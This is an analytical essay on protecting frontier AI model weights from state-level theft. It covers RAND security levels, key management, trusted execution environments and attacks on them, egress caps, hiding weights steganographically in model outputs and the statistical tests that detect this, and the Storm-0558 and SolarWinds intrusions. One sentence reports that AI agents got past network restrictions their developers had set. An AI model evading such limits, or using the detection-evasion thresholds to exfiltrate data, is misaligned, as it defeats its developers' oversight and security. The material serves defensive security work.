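Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code next to the weights in a secure environment that caps how much data comes out. Those who need complete freedom can work in an isolated room on computers with no outside connection, but they cannot carry electronics in or out. RAND considers the isolated room promising but expensive and hard to scale. It may also get harder to be sure that nobody is carrying a device.

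The service on the engineer's laptop can now send the model questions, run approved experiments and perhaps slowly send out a little data, but it cannot reach the isolated room. The drawback is that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, need full access to the weights and fit none of the three arrangements.

*Security Architecture Overview*, part of a proposed standard for SL5, puts all training, running and fine-tuning of the model, along with research on its internals, inside "weight enclaves" that contain as little software as possible. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. AI models carry out their own experiments outside the enclaves, elsewhere on a network with no external connections.

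### A second person's approval

These interfaces protect the weights only while the intruder cannot change the interfaces themselves. If the engineer can edit the code that answers requests, the intruder can edit it too and make it return the weights. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass these checks, whether through a "force" option in the software or by editing the files directly.

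An intruder who controls two laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. At SL4, a change to the interface code therefore has to wait, for example for 24 hours, so that other people can see and block it. At SL5, nobody, however senior, may work with the system alone.

SL2 has a weaker version of this protection. Staff must authenticate with a hardware security key for every sensitive action, or re-authenticate after a short period such as 60 seconds. This stops someone who has only a stolen password, but it does less against an intruder on the engineer's own laptop, who can act just after the engineer has used the key.

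### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Under the SL3 benchmark, up to 100 people may run their own code under an output cap, up to 50 may work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and up to 20 may copy them. If these groups didn't overlap, as many as 170 people would have some special access.

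Suppose, using an invented figure, that the service has a 1% chance each year of compromising any given person's account, independently of the others.

| People with access | At least one account compromised | At least two compromised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

A group of 100 in which any two people can approve a copy is riskier than a group of 20 in which one person can. Limiting the group to 20 and requiring two approvals brings the risk below 2%. If one of the two approvals must come from a particular executive, an attacker needs that person's account as well as one of the other 20, and the chance falls to about 0.2%. That is probably too optimistic, since an executive with that power is an obvious target. The estimates also assume that accounts are compromised independently, which would not hold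 if an attacker exploited a flaw in software that everyone uses.

The experts who want very few people to have access are right about access that allows copying the weights. For everyone else, what an account can do matters more than how many accounts there are. A thousand people who can only send text and read answers add little risk of theft, apart from distillation. RAND similarly says that narrower interfaces can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

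### Locking the file and guarding the key

Encrypting the stored weights, known as encryption at rest, protects them if someone copies the file or steals the disk. SL1 calls for at least 128-bit encryption and SL2 for 256-bit. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls, adds hardware-based encryption and role-based limits on who may access the weights.

The developer then has to protect the key. At SL2 the developer must keep every key in a key management system and require authentication to use a decryption key. But if the engineer's account may request the key, the service can too. People who use the model only through interfaces never need the key, so the system can release it only to the machines that run the model.

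A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that keeps keys inside and performs operations with them on request. An intruder who controls an account authorized to use the HSM can still use it to decrypt data, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. An HSM protects small secrets well, but model weights are much harder to protect because the computers need them decrypted, at full speed and on many chips at once. Even if the stored weights are well protected, the decrypted weights end up in the memory of the servers that answer users, and an administrator of those servers can normally read that memory.

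At SL5, RAND would put the weights themselves inside HSM-like devices built for AI. These devices could run and fine-tune the model, but their hardware would prevent them from ever outputting the weights. RAND compares this to how certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, protect their most important keys. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. Open questions include how such devices would keep the weights synchronised across chips during training and how to stop someone reconstructing the weights from results.

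RAND's SL5 list also rules out any way of recovering a lost key. An intruder can exploit a recovery procedure by posing as an employee who has been locked out. Without one, however, the developer risks accidentally destroying its own model by losing the key. Giving each copy of the weights a separate key would limit the loss to one copy.

### A stolen key at Microsoft

Spies also steal keys in order to use them. The best public account of such a case is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Board links to China, used a stolen key to break into email at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the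 State Department.

Storm-0558 could get into email accounts without a password by forging login tokens. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail servers accept the token if the signature is valid. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

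Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security team saw unusual access to mailboxes, and the next day an alert rule the team had written went off several times. The rule relied on logs that came only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft first assumed that the group had compromised devices or stolen ordinary logins, and did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June.

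When the Board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key, and was investigating 46 hypotheses. Microsoft had said in September 2023 that the group probably used an engineer's account to reach a snapshot of a signing system's memory, which contained the key and was left by a crash in 2021. It later found no snapshot containing the key, but did not correct its statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The group did get into Microsoft's network in 2021, using the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, and looked for documents about identity systems, but there is no direct evidence that it took the key then.

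The crash theory may be wrong, but weights could leak in the way it describes. A server that runs a model also holds secrets in memory, and a snapshot taken for debugging could contain part of the weights. If a developer guards its weight files but gives ordinary engineers access to crash reports, the reports could still expose part of the weights.

For a developer, a stolen signing key would be worse than a stolen laptop, because the key management system relies on the identity system to verify who is making a request. An intruder with the signing key can forge tokens and pose as an approved server, or as both of the people who must approve a copy. Key theft is part of the larger problem of how far an intruder can get by taking over such administrative systems.

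The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Its advice to cloud companies includes these measures:

- Replace keys automatically and often, for example monthly.
- Store keys in isolated systems such as HSMs where possible, though the Board accepts that traditional HSMs may not cope with some scales of use.
- Limit what each key can open, for example to one customer.
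- Keep a record of every token issued, and refuse tokens that are not on it.
- Log all access to keys, and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

Most of this applies directly to a developer's identity system. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in late June, Storm-0558 went back to phishing almost immediately, so cancelling the key had forced it to start again from outside. Replacing keys does less for the weights themselves. If an intruder has copied both the encrypted weights and their key, replacing the key doesn't protect them, because the old key still opens the stolen file.

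Security researchers connect Storm-0558 with Operation Aurora and with the theft from RSA that preceded the attack on Lockheed Martin. If they are right, the same people have spent more than a decade stealing or trying to steal secrets that give access to other organisations' systems. The keys that decrypt a developer's model weights would be a similar target.

### Releasing a key only to known software

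Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory, relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. A typical release of a key works like this:

1. The server starts a TEE and loads the program that runs the model.
2. The processor takes a measurement of the program, a kind of fingerprint, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The result is an attestation, which *Crossroads* (2026) describes as a signed statement that ties an output to the specific program that produced it.
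3. The key management system checks the signature against the manufacturer's key and the fingerprint against a list of approved programs.
4. If both match, it sends the decryption key to the TEE, which decrypts the weights inside.

The service on the engineer's laptop now gains little even if it gets administrator access to the server. The memory it can read is encrypted, and if it replaces the program with one that copies the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches, so that program never receives the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this approach was the next strategic step for protecting weights. At SL4, RAND says the TEE must resist physical attack, generate the key itself and keep it inside, and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's response.

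These conditions matter because attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the hardware will still attest to it. Anyone who can add a fingerprint to the approved list can also get the key. The check also relies on the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake TEE. It adds that they could not necessarily decrypt a TEE already running. However, a fake TEE would be enough to get the key, because the system would release the key to it.

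The hardware has also had ordinary flaws. The same survey describes ÆPIC Leak, a mistake in a processor's internal code that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. A key management system should therefore refuse keys to processors with known flaws, even when their attestations are valid.

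### Attacks that need a hand on the machine

In 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks on these processors that work from outside the chip. All involve fitting a device called an interposer to a server's memory.

| Attack | Access needed | What it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | A device fitted between the memory modules and their slots | Secrets held in a TEE |
| WireTap | A device on the memory connection | The server version of SGX, Intel's older TEE technology |
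| TEE.fail | A device on the memory connection of servers with DDR5, the current memory type | Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, including attestation keys |

The description of WireTap is based on its title, as cited in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI developers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to take attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They used such keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips, so that AI work ran unprotected while appearing protected.

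*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same design choice. The affected processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can compare the results. Fixing this requires new hardware inside the processor. Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. According to *TEE Anchor*, waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026.

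The service on the engineer's laptop cannot do any of this because it has no physical access to the data centre. A bribed technician might be able to, so SL4 requires further approval before any one or two people can physically reach the protected machines. Protection is weakest for installations on a customer's premises, since the customer controls the building.

An attestation key stolen from one genuine server, anywhere in the world, could let another computer pass as genuine. *πCreds* (2026) says that extracting these keys "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a register of its own machines and releasing weight keys only to those, so that a valid signature from an unknown server is not enough to obtain them. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar approach, in which an organisation vouches for its own hardware.

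SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Vendors generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim their products stop. This is defensible for a company that sells processors, but it leaves unmet RAND's first condition for SL4, protection against physical attack.

### Confidential computing on AI chips in 2026

When RAND wrote in 2024, confidential computing on AI chips was new and not ready for production. It is now an ordinary commercial product, and many companies offer to run language models in hardware-isolated environments, according to *πCreds*. Many of these workloads slow down very little, because most of the added time comes from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip. Developers therefore have much less reason to reject confidential computing because of speed.

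*Security Architecture Overview* notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attack on that processor also weakens the AI chip. It also points to "composition attacks", in which an intruder gets data out by combining operations that the system allows individually. Current products have no mechanism against these attacks.

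The proposed standard considers two options. One is for the AI chip to control access to its own memory, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the main processor. The other is for the developer to restrict the chips to a fixed set of programs that it has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. The developer could do this without the chipmaker's help, but the software would be more complicated to build. Hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them has to press chipmakers for them while the next generation of chips is still being designed.

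## Limiting how much data can leave

Even if the intelligence service gets past all of these controls, perhaps through a flaw in one server's confidential computing, and can read the decrypted weights in that server's memory, it still has to move them to its own computers. That takes time because the file is large and the developer controls how fast data can leave.

Larger models take longer to copy under an egress cap, and RAND expects the most capable ones to keep growing. The cap does not protect small secrets such as a decryption key, which is only 32 bytes long.

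### How long a terabyte takes

A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 TB if the developer stores each weight in one byte. Dividing those 8 trillion bits by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the shortest time a thief would need to transfer the weights.

The last column of the table estimates how likely the developer is to catch the thief before the copy is complete. It uses Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, 122 days, and again makes the crude assumption that the chance of discovery is the same every day.

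| Outbound limit | Time to move 1 TB | Chance of catching the thief first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | Almost none |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 0.5% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 5% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 41% |
| 0.23 Mbit/s | 400 days | 90% |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 2.5 years | 99.5% |

A limit of 1 Mbit/s is too high, even though it is far slower than ordinary home broadband. An intruder who goes unseen for 122 days at that speed can move about 1.3 TB, which is more than the whole model. Keeping the intruder under 1 TB for 400 days, slightly longer than the average BRICKSTORM stay, requires a limit of about 0.23 Mbit/s. For a five-year stay like Volt Typhoon's, the limit would have to be 0.05 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem.

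These odds cover only the copying, not the time the intruder needs to find the weights.

Legitimate traffic shares the link. If researchers use 0.6 Mbit/s of a 1 Mbit/s limit, a thief has 0.4 Mbit/s left and needs 231 days instead of 93 to copy out the weights. Taking more would slow the researchers down, and somebody would complain. A limit just above what the developer needs therefore protects the weights better than a higher limit on the same equipment.

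In Schwartau's time-based security, a cap on egress gives the security team more time to detect a theft and respond. If nobody looks at the traffic, a thief taking 0.1 Mbit/s still has the whole model after two and a half years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has it. That is probably true commercially, but a model that could help someone build a weapon could still do so when it is old.

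### Where to enforce the limit

The cheapest limit is a program on the server that holds the weights. It counts outgoing bytes and holds back anything above the allowance. But an intruder with administrator access can switch it off, and reading decrypted weights from memory usually requires about that much access. So the program mostly stops careless employees and intruders with less privileged accounts.

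The developer can instead put the limit in a switch or firewall at the edge of the protected network, which delays or drops excess traffic regardless of what the server does. However, the device's settings are still software, and an administrator can change them remotely. Salt Typhoon regularly takes over network equipment, so a developer that expects such an intruder should not rely on the settings alone.

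The strictest option is for the developer to remove every fast outbound connection from the protected machines and leave one whose hardware can send no more than, say, 1 Mbit/s. No command can raise this limit, so an intruder would need somebody in the building to change the equipment. Incoming data can still arrive quickly over a separate link that only carries traffic inwards.

In several incidents during 2026, AI agents got past network restrictions their developers had set, so a limit on outgoing data also has to work against software running inside the protected network.

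Even a physical limit can fail if the developer applies it to each server separately. Suppose 10,000 servers each hold the weights and each can send 1 Mbit/s. Together they can send 10 Gbit/s, so if each one leaks a different piece, 1 TB leaves in about 13 minutes. The limit has to cover the total traffic leaving the protected area, including traffic on the network that administrators use to manage the machines.

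The period over which the developer measures the limit also matters. An average of 1 Mbit/s over 30 days allows 324 GB a month. If the link can carry 10 Gbit/s, an intruder can use up the month's allowance in under five minutes and then wait for the next month.

### A smaller file to steal

Developers often round each weight to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster, usually with little loss of quality. Rounding also shrinks the file a thief has to move.

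| Bits per weight | Size of one trillion weights | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Limit that holds for 400 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 TB | 185 days | 0.46 Mbit/s |
| 8 | 1 TB | 93 days | 0.23 Mbit/s |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 46 days | 0.12 Mbit/s |
| 1 | 0.125 TB | 12 days | 0.03 Mbit/s |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that companies commonly serve models compressed by a factor of two or even four. They argue that a thief could compress a model much further, by a factor of 16 to 100, because a thief doesn't have to run the compressed model efficiently for customers and can use computing power later to repair a badly damaged copy.

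Brown and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their headline range suggests. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 14 times, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After the repair, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was only 1.6% lower. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and given far less repair training, did much worse. It scored 48.5% on the same exam, where guessing gives 25%. The claims for larger models depend on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and Brown and colleagues did not test those models on tasks. The most capable models are hundreds of times bigger than either of the two they did test.

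A cautious developer would still base its limit on the size of a compressed copy. Planning for four bits per weight is reasonable now, since companies already run models at that precision. Planning for one bit would be prudent if the developer can tolerate the tighter limit. A developer can also keep the full-precision copy off its public servers, so that an intruder there finds only the rounded version.

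Brown and colleagues also tried defences built into the model, such as making the weights harder to compress. They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that lets the developer show where a stolen copy came from. The watermark needs few resources and is fairly robust, but it only helps after the theft.

### Why RAND's experts disagreed

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting the output of systems that have access to the weights. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and could be applied without restricting legitimate use much. Others thought they would be ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming legitimate use.

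RAND's summary of the debate gives neither side's reasons. Based on the arithmetic, each side seems to be right about a different kind of system. Which side is right depends on how much data the system has to send out compared with the size of the weights.

If 100 researchers on a research cluster each need 100 MB of results a day, which is a lot of text, they use 10 GB a day together, or about 0.93 Mbit/s. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would hardly affect them. Cutting it to 0.23 Mbit/s leaves each of them 25 MB a day, which is still enough for charts and written results but far too little for copying out large recordings of the model's internal activity. Researchers would have to analyse those recordings next to the weights, as under RAND's SL3 arrangements.

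A public service for millions of people, however, may send out more data in a week than the weights contain. In that case, a limit high enough for its answers to customers would also let the weights out.

### Limits around internal work

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter security that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The new measures included "preliminary" limits on data leaving the secure environments where the weights are kept. Anthropic considered these limits more experimental than the other measures it highlighted.

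The limits first helped Anthropic understand its own network better. To set them, it had to work out what data was leaving its systems, and this helped it detect and respond to intrusions. The limits did not yet give the protection against theft that Anthropic wanted, but it expected them to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

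In that account, Anthropic gave no figure for the limits and did not require the protections to withstand state programmes that specifically target the company. The account is decent evidence that an AI company can operate under some limit on outbound data, but not that it could operate under one strict enough to delay an intelligence service.

The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would have hardware cap the data leaving each enclave that holds model weights. The cap is meant to limit the loss even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues note that this depends on the model being substantially larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, the developer needs other controls.

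They suggest several ways to stay under the cap:

- Put systems that need a lot of data from the model inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary.
- Send out only the final answer and drop the reasoning text that the model writes first.
- Combine results inside and send out the totals.
- Have the protected model write only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out.

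Anything bigger than the cap allows has to leave on encrypted drives. This could badly hurt training across several sites, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates. A round of updates as big as a 1 TB model would take 93 days to send through a 1 Mbit/s link. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some types of training might work with drives moving between the sites once a day, and they list the problem among their most important open questions. Drives also reopen a physical route out, so the developer has to guard the encryption keys and the people carrying the drives as carefully as the link.

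The document, a first draft from March 2026, does not specify the speed limits. Thiergart and colleagues say each organisation should set its own according to the size of its models and the threats it expects.

Their protected network has no connection to the outside world, so the design suits a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research. They expect such a developer to get more of the model's value from automated research than from customers. RAND's SL5 benchmark similarly keeps the weights on completely isolated networks "except for production use", and RAND says that protecting a production model at that level needs more research.

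### When the answers outweigh the model

Suppose a model's customers together receive 1 million tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token. The service then sends out 4 MB a second (32 Mbit/s), which adds up to 1 TB in about three days. Any limit high enough to serve these customers therefore also lets 1 TB leave in that time.

This is worst for small, popular models. In seven hours, a 100 GB model with the same traffic sends out as much data as its weights contain. A 10 TB model that produces only 10,000 tokens a second would take about eight years. A developer's biggest model is usually the one most worth stealing, and it may also be the easiest to protect this way, at least until it becomes popular.

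Speech and video make the problem harder. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages of 500 words a day, which is about 27 KB at the same 4 bytes per token. In another scenario, the user also receives half an hour of speech, which at an assumed 32 kbit/s is about 7 MB, or 270 times as much data as the text.

An intruder can't send out the weights directly as answers, because even simple filters would catch long strings of numbers. A second language model can also flag text that it rates as unusually unpredictable. But an intruder who controls the server that generates the answers can hide data in ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography, and an accomplice with customer accounts can collect it.

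Brown and colleagues describe the time this takes with a simple formula:

T = M / (E × N × s)

Stealing a model by hiding its weights in its output takes about M / (E × N × s) days, where M is the size of the compressed model, E is the output each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the thief had 10,000 accounts and could use 1% of the output, both invented figures, stealing 1 TB would take about 1,000 years at ten pages of text per account per day, or about four years at half an hour of speech.

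The formula also shows what the developer can control. The developer can limit how much each account receives, look for groups of accounts that belong to the same person, and reduce s by checking the answers.

### Checking the answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then uses random numbers to pick a token. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called the seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the pick should be the same, so a developer who keeps the seed can repeat it.

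*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Keri Warr of Anthropic and four other researchers, describes a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate trusted machine then repeats the token sampling for a random subset of the answers and compares the results with the record. If an intruder has changed tokens to hide data, some of those tokens won't match.

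Repeating the draws takes less compute than generating the answer did, because the trusted machine can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. The machine also needs to check only a small sample of answers. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry hidden data, checking 100,000 random messages, or one in 5,000, would turn up about 1,000 bad ones.

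Even honest draws don't always match, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this occasionally changes which token is chosen. In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently, and an intruder can hide data in that variation.

The researchers calculated that, for a model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5% of the information in the answers could carry hidden data without being flagged. At that limit, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

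The calculation holds only if the intruder can't alter the records, predict which answers the developer will check, or control the checking machine. It would fail if the intruder had an administrator account that works on both the public servers and the checking machine. The checking machine also needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must guard too. But the machine only has to send out short reports, so its egress limit can be extremely low.

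### Fewer false alarms

The 2025 scheme sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, but leaves the developer to decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried raising one at the first dangerous token. On four models, this rule set off an alarm in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers, and it missed every theft by an intruder who didn't know the seed. The researchers chose the rule themselves, so the results count more against the simplest way to use the scheme than against the scheme itself.

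Their alternative gathers weak evidence over many answers, rather like a gambler's stake. The stake starts at 1, and after each answer the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often A is 1 in honest traffic, and λ is the size of the bet, which is fixed before the test is run on the answer.

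Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5, the largest bet the test allows in that case. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. In honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If an intruder's changes raise the share of mismatches to half, the stake passes 200 after about ten answers.

The alarm goes off when the stake has grown 200-fold. A gambler who never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of reaching that point, however long they play. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% in case they estimated q too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. A developer that ran a separate test on each of 10,000 servers could expect no more than about 100 false alarms over the life of the system, which a security team could investigate.

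The test caught every simulated theft by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who know the seed can restrict themselves to changes that look like rounding differences. Against them, the test always caught a leak of about 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers on one model, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token on another, because that model's normal answers contained more mismatches, which made the leak harder to distinguish.

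Missing a leak that slow may be acceptable for the weights. If every answer from the million-token-per-second service leaked 0.03 bits per token to the thief, stealing 1 TB would take more than eight years. A copy compressed to one bit per weight would take about a year, so developers can't ignore compression even at this leak rate.

The 1% guarantee applies only while traffic resembles what the developer used to set q. The developer has to measure again if the serving software or the mix of prompts changes, and an accomplice who chooses prompts carefully might exploit differences from the original traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested only fairly small models, with at most 32 billion weights, and only over short runs.

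They warn that even a slow leak can expose small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit decryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. A public-facing server should therefore never be able to read a key that decrypts anything beyond its own copy of the weights.

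## What remains exposed when the last steps are hardened

Even with all of these controls around the weights, there is a strong argument for early disruption. An intruder who stays for months may take over the systems that run the controls, and some kinds of harm don't require sending a large file out of the network.

### The systems behind the controls

Every control near the weights depends on the control plane, the systems that administer other systems. An intruder who takes over one part of it can undo particular safeguards.

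| System the intruder controls | What they could then do |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Log in as an approved engineer, or as both people who must approve a copy |
| Software deployment | Send an altered program to the servers that hold the weights |
| Configuration | Raise the egress limit in a switch, or add a program to the list that may receive keys |
| Logging | Delete the records of all this |

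A cap built into the hardware of the outgoing link would survive all four, but most of the other controls would not. An intruder who has just taken over an engineer's laptop is still far from reaching any of these systems, but state groups have stayed hidden for years, long enough to learn who administers each one.

### SolarWinds

The best-documented example is the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020. SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks, and many US federal agencies used it. The US government later attributed the intrusion to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

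| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 2019 or earlier | The intruders enter SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | They start inserting a backdoor |
| Late March to early June 2020 | Customers can download updates that contain it |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, finds an intruder in its own network |
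| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds about the backdoor |

SolarWinds never established how the intruders got in. It considers three routes most likely: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as phishing. Its first estimate of how long they had been inside was also too short. *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, starts the timeline in September 2019, but investigators later found signs of access at least nine months before the October 2019 test.

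The intruders attacked Orion's build system, which turns the source code that programmers write into the program that customers install. A tool called SUNSPOT inserted the SUNBURST backdoor during that step. The intruders left the source code unchanged, so reviewing every line of it would not have revealed the backdoor, and SolarWinds sent out the compromised program as an ordinary update.

According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the SolarWinds backdoor lay dormant on a customer's machine for about two weeks, then gathered information and contacted the intruders' server. The intruders decided which victims were worth pursuing. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

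CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) explains that in some networks the SVR's intruders stole the certificate that the victim's own login server used to sign tokens. They could then forge tokens and enter the victim's Microsoft cloud accounts without a password or a second factor. In other cases they changed the cloud settings so that the victim's accounts trusted an additional identity provider. Storm-0558 later forged tokens in much the same way, using a key stolen from Microsoft itself.

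Multifactor authentication didn't stop the forged tokens, because the cloud service accepted their signatures as proof that the login server had already done the checks. A developer's key management system could accept forged tokens in the same way.

### How somebody finally noticed

SolarWinds had at least two chances to find the backdoor before December 2020, when customers reported problems. It investigated one report with the customer and two security companies, but they did not find the cause. The other report, in November, did not lead SolarWinds to the backdoor either.

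Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told Congress how FireEye, the company he ran, detected an intrusion. An alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye asked the employee, who had not registered one. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, he called it a "severity-zero alert" at first.

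More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. After running out of other leads on how the intruder got in, they took apart all of the company's SolarWinds software and found the implant. FireEye published ways to detect it on 13 December. It also worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a feature in the backdoor's code that stopped it from running, but this didn't remove intruders from networks where they had already moved beyond the backdoor.

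Both sides of the argument about security spending can cite this case. An ordinary check on an employee's account, far from any guarded data, exposed a campaign against dozens of organisations because somebody followed up the alarm. But the alarm came almost two years after the intruders entered SolarWinds, and they had already got into the tools that FireEye uses to test its customers' security. FireEye was also unusually well equipped. Mandia said the victims had no idea until the police or a business partner told them.

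Customers' early defences could hardly have stopped an update from a trusted supplier. A cautious customer might have delayed installing it, but would have had to wait more than eight months, leaving known flaws unpatched. Limiting outgoing connections worked much better. SolarWinds says the backdoor could not affect customers who ran Orion on servers without internet access, because the backdoor could not contact the intruders.

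### Separating the administration of the weights

Supporters of last-step protection can answer that the weight servers should not trust the office network's control plane. The weights would have their own identity system, with separate accounts and machines for the administrators. An intruder with the office's signing certificate could forge an office login, but the weight servers wouldn't accept it. In the earlier calculation, this change brought the chance of theft back down from 37% to 18.5%.

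Software still has to enter the weight environment, so the developer also needs a way to detect a poisoned build. After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the results, so an intruder now has to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reproducible builds in their measures against standard operations by the strongest state services. With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces exactly the same program, so anyone with the code can check the result on a different machine. Comparing builds could have exposed the attackers' October 2019 test, four months before the backdoor.

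Comparing builds does not catch malicious source code, or a supplier's poisoned component that goes into every copy. A second reviewer might catch the malicious code, but the poisoned component puts the developer in the position of Orion's customers. For an AI developer, the comparison matters most for programs that are allowed to receive the decryption keys, because attestation would not expose a program that an intruder altered before the developer approved it.

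Logs can reveal forged logins. A login server normally records an event when it issues a token, so a forged token leaves a login at the cloud service with no matching record on the login server. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* recommends searching for such mismatches. The search works only if the intruder can't erase the record of the login or fake the missing one. The developer should therefore send both logs to a store that the administrators of those systems cannot alter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest write-once storage for critical records. An intruder could still stop a system from sending its logs, so the developer also needs an alert for when logs suddenly stop arriving.

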